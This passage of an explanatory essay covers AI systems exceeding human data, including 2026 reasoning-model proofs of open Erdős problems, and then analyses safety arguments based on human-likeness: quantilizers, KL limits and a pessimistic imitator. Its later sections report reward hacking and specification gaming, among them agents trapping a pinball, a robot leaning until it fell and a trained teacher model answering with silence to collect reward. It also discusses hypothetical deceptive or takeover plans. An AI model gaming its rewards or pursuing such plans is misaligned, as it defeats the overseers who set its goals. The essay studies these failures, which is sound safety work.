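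One of their tasks was to write a program that packs irregular pieces tightly, scored from 0 to 100. Their system scored 91.89, ahead of the best human program in the benchmark at 89.10. OpenEvolve, using the same frozen GLM-5.2 without training, scored 78.36, but it had only 500 rounds, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training.

A closer comparison used gpt-oss-120b to write the programs. The system scored 83.19 when a small adviser was trained for it, and 83.72 when gpt-oss-120b itself was trained, which cost more than twice as much. With GLM-5.2 writing the programs instead, the system with the small adviser scored 91.89. The quality of the frozen model that writes the programs therefore seems to matter more than which of the two models is trained.

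The same paper shows that public records are becoming harder to use as a human baseline. On the graphics processor task, the best human time in the January study was 1,371 microseconds. By October, the top comparable entry on the public leaderboard took 1,128 microseconds, just under the new system's 1,129. Jiang and colleagues could not reliably tell which public entries came from people and which from AI systems.

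## Open mathematical problems solved by reasoning models

Reasoning models write long chains of thought before they answer. Unlike the program searches in the previous section, they can attempt a proof without a score for partial progress. In 2026, they settled several conjectures that mathematicians had failed to resolve for decades. Most of the announcements came from the companies that built the models. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, quote the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that "successes are announced and failures are not", which makes it impossible to work out a success rate.

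### Sixty-eight Erdős problems

Adamczewski and Bloom fixed the list of problems in advance. Thomas Bloom runs a website that catalogues the many hundreds of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. From the 652 still open in August 2026, he chose 68 that seemed especially difficult and interesting. Many Erdős problems that AI had solved earlier were obscure, but mathematicians had worked on most of the 68 for decades, so they are a demanding human baseline.

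Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test in which models had to prove or disprove open conjectures in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. Five models each got one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours and no human help. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Further attempts with Astra, often with larger budgets, brought its total to five. All the attempts together cost over $220,000.

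| Problem | Conjecture, roughly | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | If all subsets of n whole numbers have different sums, the largest number is at least a fixed fraction of 2ⁿ | False | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | A graph can be very nearly two-colourable and still need infinitely many colours | False | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | The sums of pairs from n numbers have many more than log n prime factors between them | True | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
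| 548 | A graph with enough edges contains every tree of a given size | True | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Every rational exponent from 1 up to 2 describes how many edges some two-colourable graph allows | True | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem 1, which dates from 1931, concerns how small the largest number in a set of n positive whole numbers can be if all its subsets have different sums. The 16 subsets of 1, 2, 4 and 8 have different sums, and so do those of 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest number is smaller. For large n, mathematicians had found sets whose largest number was about 22% of 2ⁿ. Astra proved that this percentage can be as small as you like if n is large enough.

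Astra solved problems 74 and 126 on every attempt, so these solutions were not rare samples. But each attempt lasted between 5 and 19 hours, during which the model could write many drafts and test them in Lean. All 172 attempts on 56 of the remaining conjectures failed, about three attempts per conjecture. A model with a one-in-three chance of solving a problem would fail three times in a row about 30% of the time, so these failures are only weak evidence that Astra can't solve any particular one.

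By 29 October, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a single release by OpenAI.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, written largely by an unreleased model. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, an average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it published results on roughly 9% of them. OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%.

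OpenAI supplied machine-checked Lean proofs for about 42% of the main results, and Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still gave that figure in late November. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or repairable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day and revised 14 others. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* traces the withdrawals to one sign error, which undermined one manuscript and the two that depended on it. None of the three had a Lean proof, according to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI*.

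Even when Lean accepts a proof, a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the open problem, as SiliconANGLE (2026) pointed out about an earlier set of OpenAI results. For example, if a conjecture concerns whole numbers greater than 1 but the formal version mistakenly says "positive whole numbers less than 1", Lean will accept a trivial proof because there are no such numbers. Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October that nobody had yet confirmed the match for the 372 problems.

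The written proof can also differ from the formal one. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluids. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof didn't match the one in the paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, but by a different argument.

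One of the best-checked headline results concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how prime numbers are spaced. OpenAI supplied a Lean proof, someone outside the company repeated the check, and the formal statement is only nine lines long. By contrast, the manuscript on whether an algorithm can tell which equations have solutions in fractions relies on two other new results that were still unconfirmed in October. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked through 30 manuscripts in his field, found seven relevant, only one of which had a Lean proof, and expects acceptance to take time.

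OpenAI announced three more results on 26 October. The first is a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held belief about how slow certain algorithms must be. UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* says OpenAI published a Lean proof and that a group including two of the people who proposed the hypothesis would examine the work. The second is a proof of the Kakeya conjecture in geometry, and OpenAI released the model's output for mathematicians to study. The third concerns Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind three of the four fundamental forces.

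### Old solutions, known methods and new ideas

A correct answer to a problem listed as open isn't always new. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions" to ten unsolved Erdős problems. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that GPT-5 had found existing papers that Bloom didn't know about. Bloom's website lists a problem as open when he knows of no solution, and he called the announcement "a dramatic misinterpretation". Tao thought that such literature searches were the most immediate use of AI in mathematics. These searches aren't evidence against a cap on imitation, because a person had already written each solution.

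The Riemann result shows how far known methods can go. The Riemann hypothesis says that all the zeros in question have real part 1/2. Mathematicians had previously been able to exclude zeros only from a region that gets thinner and thinner, whereas the new proof excludes every real part above 7/8. Leech and colleagues say that the manuscript introduces a new sieve, a kind of counting tool, but describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. The number theorist Frank Calegari nevertheless called it a result "that no one ever imagined would be proved without also getting RH", meaning the full hypothesis. A combination of known methods can therefore be far beyond what experts expected. (OpenAI says this result didn't come from its standard procedure, so it may have taken much more than three hours of computing.)

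The Yang–Mills proof extends techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* quotes the physicist Edward Witten as saying that "if there had been ten Balabans, this would have been done by the 1990s". In his view, people lacked the time for this proof more than the ability. Five physicists convened by OpenAI checked that the Lean statement matched the problem and said on 10 November that they were satisfied with the proof, but they don't claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written version. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, the mathematical physicist Peter Woit objects that the official prize problem explicitly excludes this weak form of existence proof. He disputes what OpenAI says the theorem achieves, which doesn't imply that the proof is wrong.

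The best-documented candidate for a new idea is an OpenAI model's disproof, in May 2026, of a conjecture by Erdős. He had conjectured that among n points in a plane, the largest possible number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows only slightly faster than n. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* quotes a colleague of the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman who credited the model with "ingenious ideas". Tsimerman had tried and failed to disprove the conjecture himself. Bloom counts the result among three that mark a "watershed moment" for AI in mathematics. But the 18-page proof relies on a deep theorem that people had already proved. Lean's library didn't contain that theorem, which is the main reason the formal version runs to 1.2 million lines.

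Even a short proof can be hard to classify. Problem 548 in the table, open since 1962, says that a graph with n points and more than (k − 2)n/2 edges contains every tree with k points. (A tree is a connected graph without loops.) Astra's proof considers every way of listing the points in order and counts how many later points are joined to the first one. If the graph has m edges, the total over all orders is 2m(n − 1)!, because each edge can have either end first and the other n − 1 points can follow in any order. An inductive argument then shows that if some tree is missing, the total is at most (k − 2)n!. So

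2m(n − 1)! ≤ (k − 2)n!, and therefore m ≤ (k − 2)n/2

This contradicts the assumption about the number of edges. Counting the same thing in two ways is a standard technique, and the hard part is choosing what to count. Bloom calls the proof "surprisingly short and elegant". He and Adamczewski warn that experts may need time to distinguish a significant new idea from a repackaging of existing work. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, credits OpenAI's October papers with "clever new ideas", but mathematicians have not yet worked through most of them.

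### What a proof checker adds to human text

These results refute the claim that a system that starts from human text can't go beyond human knowledge, but they don't show that selection from an imitation prior can do this, because reinforcement learning had very probably changed the models a great deal. OpenAI researchers told Scientific American that they used reinforcement learning to train their 2025 mathematical olympiad model, and that letting it think for hours brought surprising further gains. Silver and Sutton, who argued that imitation "in isolation" isn't enough, could reasonably cite the new proofs as support for their view.

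Silver and Sutton's own example, AlphaProof, shows what training on machine-checked proofs can add to selection. Suppose a prover tries 1,000 arguments for a theorem that nobody has proved, and one passes the check. No human text showed which one would work. Selection would keep that proof, but reward training also makes similar arguments more likely in future, which helps with harder theorems. If the success rate for such arguments rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10, the chance of proving a theorem that needs two of them in a row rises from one in a million to one in a hundred.

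A proof checker adds information about which arguments are valid, but it doesn't supply ideas, so the model still has to find an occasional valid argument itself. Someone also has to choose the theorems, and the checker doesn't measure whether a theorem is important.

### Comparing a base model with its trained successor

To separate the effect of selection from that of reward training, researchers could give a base model and its reward-trained successor the same open problems, proof checker and amount of computing. Giving them the same number of attempts would be unfair, because the trained model may reason for hours in one attempt, using as much computing as thousands of short attempts by the base model. The base model might also fail only because it writes poor Lean code. Training it further on proofs written by people would make this less likely and would still count as imitation. The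 problems would have to remain unsolved until after both models' training data cutoffs.

FrontierMath Erdős comes close to this design. It gave five models the same checker and nominally the same budget. Four scored zero, so a checker and $300 of computing aren't enough with every model. But none of the five was a base model, so the scores can't show what reward training contributed. The budgets also weren't quite equal. OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices, so the researchers calculated its spending from an older model's lower prices, and its failed attempts really cost $545 to $572. They corrected for this by not counting a solution to problem 1 that cost $405.

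A set of 68 very hard problems is also too small to compare models precisely. Astra scored 2 out of 68, and a second model with the same average chance of success per problem could still score zero up to 13% of the time. Easier problems would give more successes to compare. Adamczewski and Bloom mention two larger collections. One has 353 formal statements of Erdős problems and variants, and a proof-searching system resolved nine of them. The other has 492 conjectures about number sequences.

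If the base model solved even a few open problems, selection alone would have produced proofs that no mathematician had published. The closest existing evidence is the improved cap set bound that FunSearch obtained with StarCoder by finding a construction that a computer could score. If the base model solved none, the result would be harder to interpret, because solving an open problem might take millions of samples.

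## What useful outputs in the tail mean for safety arguments based on human-likeness

Some safety proposals rely on anchoring, the hope that outputs drawn from an imitation prior stay close to what people would do, and so stay safe. People who want to cure a disease or make money on the stock market rarely come up with a plan that would kill millions or crash the economy, so a good imitator rarely will either. If a computer selects only mildly among the imitator's outputs, for example by keeping the best of ten, the chance of a catastrophe should stay small.

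The main attraction of a safety argument based on human-likeness is that nobody has to list everything that could go wrong. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015) describes a hypothetical AI system that lowers cancer rates by making another fatal illness more common. A scoring rule that counts only cancer cases would give this plan a high score. But people trying to cure cancer don't suggest it, so it would be very rare in an imitation prior even if the designers had never thought of it.

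However, record-breaking searches select much more strongly than picking the best of ten samples does. FunSearch needed roughly 35 million samples for each cap set of record size. In a search that long, a plan that people produce one time in a million would turn up about 35 times.

### Quantilizers

In a 2016 workshop paper, Jessica Taylor of MIRI proposed limiting this risk with a quantilizer, which ranks the outputs of a trusted distribution by score and picks one at random from the best fraction q. If the trusted distribution is an imitation prior and q = 0.1, the system picks from the top 10% of what people would do, in proportion to how often they would do it.

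Let D(a) be the probability of output a under the trusted distribution and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. Outputs in the top fraction have Q(a) = D(a)/q, those below it have zero, and an output on the boundary gets whatever probability is left. Therefore

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

If h(a) is the harm that output a does, and no output has negative harm, multiplying both sides by h(a) and adding up over all outputs gives

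Σₐ Q(a) h(a) ≤ (1/q) Σₐ D(a) h(a)

A quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the trusted distribution. If one human plan in a million is catastrophic, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks a catastrophic plan at most once in 100,000 times, and one with q = 0.01 at most once in 10,000. Choosing the best of N samples has a similar bound, because a plan can be chosen only if it is sampled, and the chance of that is at most N times its probability. A system that always chose the highest-scoring possible plan would have no such bound, since it might choose a plan that people would produce once in 10³⁰ times.

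MIRI reports that the quantilizer is also the best strategy with this guarantee. Suppose the designers know the average harm under the trusted distribution but not which outputs cause it. In the worst case, all the harm comes from the output whose probability the selector has increased by the largest factor. To guarantee that expected harm is at most 1/q times the average, the selector must therefore not increase any output's probability by more than a factor of 1/q. A quantilizer gets the highest average score within this limit by giving the highest-scoring outputs the full increase until the total probability reaches 1.

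One objection is that a system designed to accept a good enough plan might build another AI system that maximises the score, since that is an effective way to get a good result. MIRI answers that a quantilizer will avoid this if people would rarely do it, but many people now build AI systems. If one human plan in 1,000 involved building a dangerous maximiser, there would be no useful guarantee that a quantilizer with q = 0.001 would avoid doing so.

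### Hidden benefits and three small experiments

The bound assumes that outputs have no large hidden benefits. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) divides what the designer wants into the score that the system uses and a hidden part that the score leaves out. Suppose half of people's actions have a hidden benefit of 1,000 and the other half a hidden loss of 1,000. On average, people do no hidden harm. But if the harmful half scores higher, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 will lose 1,000 every time. Carey proves that when hidden effects have no upper or lower limit, only pure imitation keeps a guarantee.

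He also tried quantilizers on three simple control tasks, each with a flawed score. In one, the system had to drive a car out of a valley but was scored on being far to the right, so a reinforcement learner stayed on the right-hand hill. In another, a simulated robot had to hop forward but was scored on leaning, and the learner leaned until it fell over. In the third, a video pinball game, the learner trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it could score indefinitely.

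Quantilizers did better than the reinforcement learners on all three tasks. With q = 0.01, a quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation of human players at hopping, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks. The theoretical guarantee applied only to pinball. The programs learned from a limited number of recorded games, so they only approximated the quantilizer in the theorem. For hopping, the top 1% of the 3,835 recordings is only about 38.

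### The ratio of harmful to useful plans

Suppose a useful plan that is better than anything people normally devise has a prior probability of one in a million. Harmful plans with equally high scores have a combined probability of one in 100 million. If a quantilizer selects only from these plans, the chance that it picks a harmful one is

10⁻⁸ / (10⁻⁶ + 10⁻⁸) ≈ 1%

If the harmful plans are as common as the useful one, the chance is 50%. The table shows that this chance depends on the ratio between the two probabilities, not on how rare the plans are.

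| Prior probability of the useful plan | Prior probability of equally high-scoring harmful plans | Chance of picking a harmful plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1 in 100 million | 1% |
| 1 in a million | 1 in a million | 50% |
| 1 in a trillion | 1 in 100 trillion | 1% |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 50% |

The quantilizer's bound can't distinguish some of these cases, because it uses the total harm under the prior. Suppose in the first case people also produce harmful, low-scoring plans one time in 10,000. The bound on the chance of harm is then about 100, which guarantees nothing because a probability can't exceed 1. The actual chance is still 1%, since the quantilizer never selects those plans. So a useless bound doesn't mean a system is dangerous, but a designer who wants to rely on the system needs another reason to think the ratio is low.

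The ratio can also change as the required score rises. Suppose the scores of harmless plans follow a bell curve, one plan in a million is harmful, and harmful plans score two standard deviations higher on average because they cut corners.

| Required score, in standard deviations above the harmless average | Harmless plans that reach it | Chance of picking a harmful plan |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 2 | 0.0002% |
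| 3 | 1 in 740 | 0.01% |
| 5 | 1 in 3.5 million | 0.5% |
| 7 | 1 in 780 billion | 18% |
| 8 | 1 in 1.6 quadrillion | 61% |

If harmful and harmless plans had the same distribution of scores, the chance of selecting a harmful one would stay at one in a million however high the required score, and anchoring would work even in the far tail. So the argument depends on whether being harmful helps a plan score well. In the AlphaEvolve experiments, a mild form of harm sometimes did help, because exploiting a gap in the evaluator was easier than solving the problem.

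*Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a forum post about building a quantilizer from a language model, makes a more pessimistic argument. A sample of what a good person would do is very unlikely to be a plan for taking over the world, but it is also very unlikely to solve a hard problem in quantum chemistry. Drawing more samples to find a solution also makes it more likely that the system finds something like a takeover plan. The model might also write as a deceptive AI that is pretending to be a brilliant and well-meaning biologist. The post concludes that a quantilizer becomes more dangerous in proportion to its power. The guarantee does weaken in that proportion, but the actual danger could grow faster or slower than the power, as the last table and the case of equal scores show.

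Designers can try to improve the ratio by scoring harm separately. If a reviewer catches 99% of harmful plans and passes every useful one, the chance of harm falls from 1% to 0.01% in the first example and from 50% to 1% in the second. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) tests such a method, using one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm. By choosing among ten samples, the method made over 90% of responses safe, compared with 60% for an earlier method. But its language model had already had safety training, and the paper notes that drawing more samples may eventually stop helping if the scoring models make errors. A harmful plan may win a long search because the reviewer can't see what is wrong with it.

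Even a 1% chance that a plan is harmful adds up if people use the system often. Over 100 independent plans, the chance that at least one is harmful is about 63%.

### Voting compared with scoring

Voting and low temperatures can also produce better answers than any demonstrator's, but they favour common outputs over those in the tail. A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability before rescaling. If an ordinary plan has probability one in 100 and a strange one has probability one in a million, the strange plan goes from being 10,000 times less likely to 100 million times less likely. Lowering the temperature therefore makes rare discoveries less likely along with rare catastrophes.

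The anchoring argument is therefore much stronger for voting than for selection by score, at least against harm that people seldom cause. But voting also reinforces common mistakes, such as leaving out a safety check that most people's plans omit.

### Many small selections

Judging a plan step by step can replace billions of attempts with about a hundred, but the saving in samples doesn't tighten the bound. Suppose a plan has ten steps, and at each step the system draws ten candidates and keeps the best. Each choice can make a given step up to ten times as likely, so the whole plan can become up to 10¹⁰, or 10 billion, times as likely. A harmful plan whose steps each have probability one in ten starts at one in 10 billion. If each of its steps would outscore every alternative, each has a 65% chance of being among the ten candidates, so the system produces the whole plan about 1.4% of the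 time. That is roughly 140 million times as often as the imitation prior would. (With rarer steps, the increase gets closer to 10 billion.)

The system has drawn only 100 candidate steps. If it had drawn 100 whole plans and kept the best, no plan could have become more than 100 times as likely. So the number of samples is a poor measure of how far a system has moved from human behaviour, including in evolutionary searches that build each round on the winners of the last. In the human-like chess programs, too, the pull towards human moves weakened as the search got longer.

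*Anchored Decoding* (2026) uses the same arithmetic to keep language models from reproducing copyrighted text. It compares the model with a second model that the developer considers safe. The log of the ratio between the probabilities the two models give a text is the sum of the log ratios for its tokens. The method can therefore set one limit for the whole text and let later tokens use what earlier ones left over.

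A designer could require that no ten-step plan become more than ten times as likely as it was under the prior. If that factor of ten is divided equally among the steps, each step can become at most 10^(1/10), or about 1.26, times as likely. That means choosing from the top 79% of candidates at each step instead of the top 10%. But the limit also applies to useful plans, so one that starts at one in a million can't rise above one in 100,000.

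### A learned imitator can differ from the person

The bounds above multiply the harm found in the imitation prior, which may be greater than the harm done by the people it imitates. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, analyse this difference for reward training. To stop a model from exploiting a flawed reward, developers often limit its distance from the base model, measured by

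KL(π ‖ β) = Σₐ π(a) log(π(a)/β(a))

where π is the trained model and β is the base model. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A model that always does something to which the base model gives probability p is at least ln(1/p) nats away from it.

Suppose a person never takes a certain action, but the imitator gives it a probability of 1% because it has seen too little of the person to rule it out. The KL divergence from the person to the imitator is only 0.01 nats, so the imitator has learned well by the usual standard. A trained model that always takes the action is 4.6 nats from the imitator but infinitely far from the person. A limit of 5 nats from the imitator would therefore allow an action the person would never take. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 could also take the action every time.

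Cohen and colleagues prove that this problem can persist even with a huge amount of data. They consider an ideal imitator that considers every hypothesis a computer program could express and gives shorter programs more weight. One hypothesis might be that a person always behaves considerately. Another might be that they behave considerately until the first time it snows in July, and then do whatever brings the most reward. Until that snow falls, both hypotheses fit the data equally well, so the second gets less weight only because it is longer. If it takes 20 more bits to write down, its weight is about a millionth of the first one's.

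After the snow, a trained model can start acting on the second hypothesis, which adds about 20 bits, or 14 nats, to its distance from the imitator. Continuing for years adds almost nothing more. Additional data rules out particular triggers, such as snow in July once it has happened, but other simple events that have never happened remain. Cohen and colleagues show that the complexity of the simplest remaining event grows extremely slowly as data accumulates, so the limit on distance can hardly be loosened as the imitator improves. The proof is about an ideal reasoner that no real computer could run, and a neural network may not give weight to such hypotheses.

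One experiment tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an open language model. The trained model played a teacher, and the untrained Mixtral played its student. The teacher received a higher reward when another program judged the student's replies more positive. Each conversation was 256 tokens long, with a total limit of 10 or 20 nats.

The teachers learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, and many empty replies fit into one conversation. With a limit of 20 nats, the teacher also switched to single spacing to fit in more. Most of the divergence from Mixtral came in the first few replies, after which Mixtral itself predicted more silence. GPT-3.5 rated the untrained teacher's transcripts better than the 10-nat teacher's 85% of the time and better than the 20-nat teacher's 89% of the time.

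Ten nats corresponds to a probability of about one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues think fewer than one in 22,000 real teachers would keep answering a worried student with silence, in which case the trained model was further from people than from Mixtral. This seems likely, but it is a guess about the training data. The experiment was also small, with three runs at 20 nats and four at 10, one of which the researchers discarded because the model had learned too little. A silent teacher isn't dangerous, but the result is relevant to anchoring because the base model gave a simple, unhelpful pattern enough probability for reward training to find it.

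The experiment also shows why a per-token limit can be misleading. Longer conversations with the same total limit had a smaller average distance per token, but their share of empty replies was about the same with a limit of 10 nats and higher with a limit of 20.

### A more cautious imitator

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the ordinary imitator with a pessimistic one. It keeps every hypothesis about the person being imitated that is still reasonably plausible, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns.

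| Action | Hypothesis 1 | Hypothesis 2 | Hypothesis 3 | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Y | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.7 |

The remaining probability of 0.3 goes to asking a person for help. If one of the three hypotheses is true, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person does. A model that stays within 10 nats of this imitator therefore also stays within 10 nats of the person, so it can't do anything the person would never do.

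The drawback is that someone has to be available to help. Cohen and others proved earlier that the cubes of the probabilities of asking at each step have a finite sum. This still allows many questions. For example, if the probability fell as one over the square root of the number of steps, the system would ask about 2,000 times in its first million steps.

Nobody yet has a practical way to build such an imitator. Several separately trained networks might stand in for the hypotheses, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, because all the networks might omit the same possibility. The method would also rule out many useful outputs in the tail. The system can't output a brilliant plan if even one plausible hypothesis implies that people would never try it. Cohen and colleagues accept this and aim for "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance"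 instead of the best possible performance.

### How much selection useful work requires

Supporters of soft optimisation (deliberately stopping short of the highest score) think it is often sufficient. A commenter on *Quantilizers and Generative Models* replied that, when the training data is safe and the task doesn't need much filtering, quantilizers are supposed to be safer than systems that don't start from human behaviour, but not safer than plain imitation. This is reasonable for a task that one person in 100 already does well enough. If catastrophic plans have a prior probability of one in a billion, q = 0.01 keeps the risk to at most one in 10 million. The commenter was more worried about whether the training data is safe.

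Yudkowsky thinks the most important tasks need abilities far beyond the human range. In a passage quoted in *Practically a Book Review*, he argues that the first people to build AI systems with general human-level ability would have to use them to stop anyone else from destroying the world. He says that if people could do this without superintelligence, they could do it now, and he knows of no way they could. On this view, a system that stays near the human range is safe but not capable enough for this task.

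Bensinger's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* gives a related reason to think the ratio is bad far into the tail. He argues that the danger comes from any sequence of actions powerful enough to achieve something very hard, whatever kind of system produces them. He imagines picking a plan at random from all possible plans that would succeed. Such a plan might use the whole world as a means to its goal, because nothing in the selection favours leaving people unharmed.

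An imitation prior is very different from a random draw of plans, since people's plans usually assume that other people should survive. A critic commenting on Bensinger's post similarly argued that training favours simple neural networks, so it doesn't pick at random from all those that perform well. This weakens the argument from random plans, but simplicity doesn't guarantee safety. In Cohen and colleagues' analysis, the unsafe behaviour keeps its probability because it is simple. None of these writers measures the ratio of harmful to useful plans in a real model.

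The mathematical results of 2026 show that a task can be very hard without being dangerous in this way, because a valid proof of an old conjecture doesn't harm anyone by being correct. The ratio is probably much worse for plans to run a company or change a country's politics, where deceiving people can help a plan succeed and no checker can rule out the deception.

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence), Byrnes (2026) accepts that imitation makes today's language models fairly safe but doesn't expect this to last. He sees only two practical ways for an AI system to do impressive things. It can imitate people, or it can search for actions that bring about some result, which he calls consequentialism. He thinks a consequentialist system is ruthless by default. For example, if its goal is to make someone happy, it might drug them.

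He thinks language models get nearly all their ability from imitation and so can't go far beyond human data. He also thinks any system that does, whether it is a modified language model or a replacement for one, will have to rely on consequentialism. He supports the claim about imitation with the studies by Karan and Du and by Yue and colleagues. But those studies tested fairly small models, and the reasoning models that later proved open conjectures very probably received much more reward training. Their success fits his prediction that going beyond human data requires something other than imitation, but it doesn't test his claim that the result will be ruthless.

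In the comments on his post, Byrnes added a thought experiment in which millions of language models spend the equivalent of thousands of years in a sealed virtual world. To make scientific progress, they would need some rule for deciding which new ideas to keep. He thinks this rule would have to depend on results, and that over the centuries it would come to matter far more than the original human text. A commenter objected that people also pursue goals when they invent things, but their social instincts restrain them, so a model that learned to imitate how people invent might learn the restraint too. Byrnes doubts that a model can learn how to invent by imitation. He thinks a model trained on the diaries of 1,000 people studying a branch of mathematics would learn that branch, along with beginners' usual mistakes, but not how to invent a new field.

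The arithmetic of repeated selection supports part of his argument about the sealed world. Thirty rounds of selection, each making an output up to ten times as likely, can make it up to 10³⁰ times as likely as it was under the prior, so the prior alone no longer guarantees much. But whether the surviving ideas would be ruthless depends on what the selection rule rewards. A rule that also rejected harmful ideas at every step could keep them from becoming much more likely than they were under the prior, as long as it detected them.
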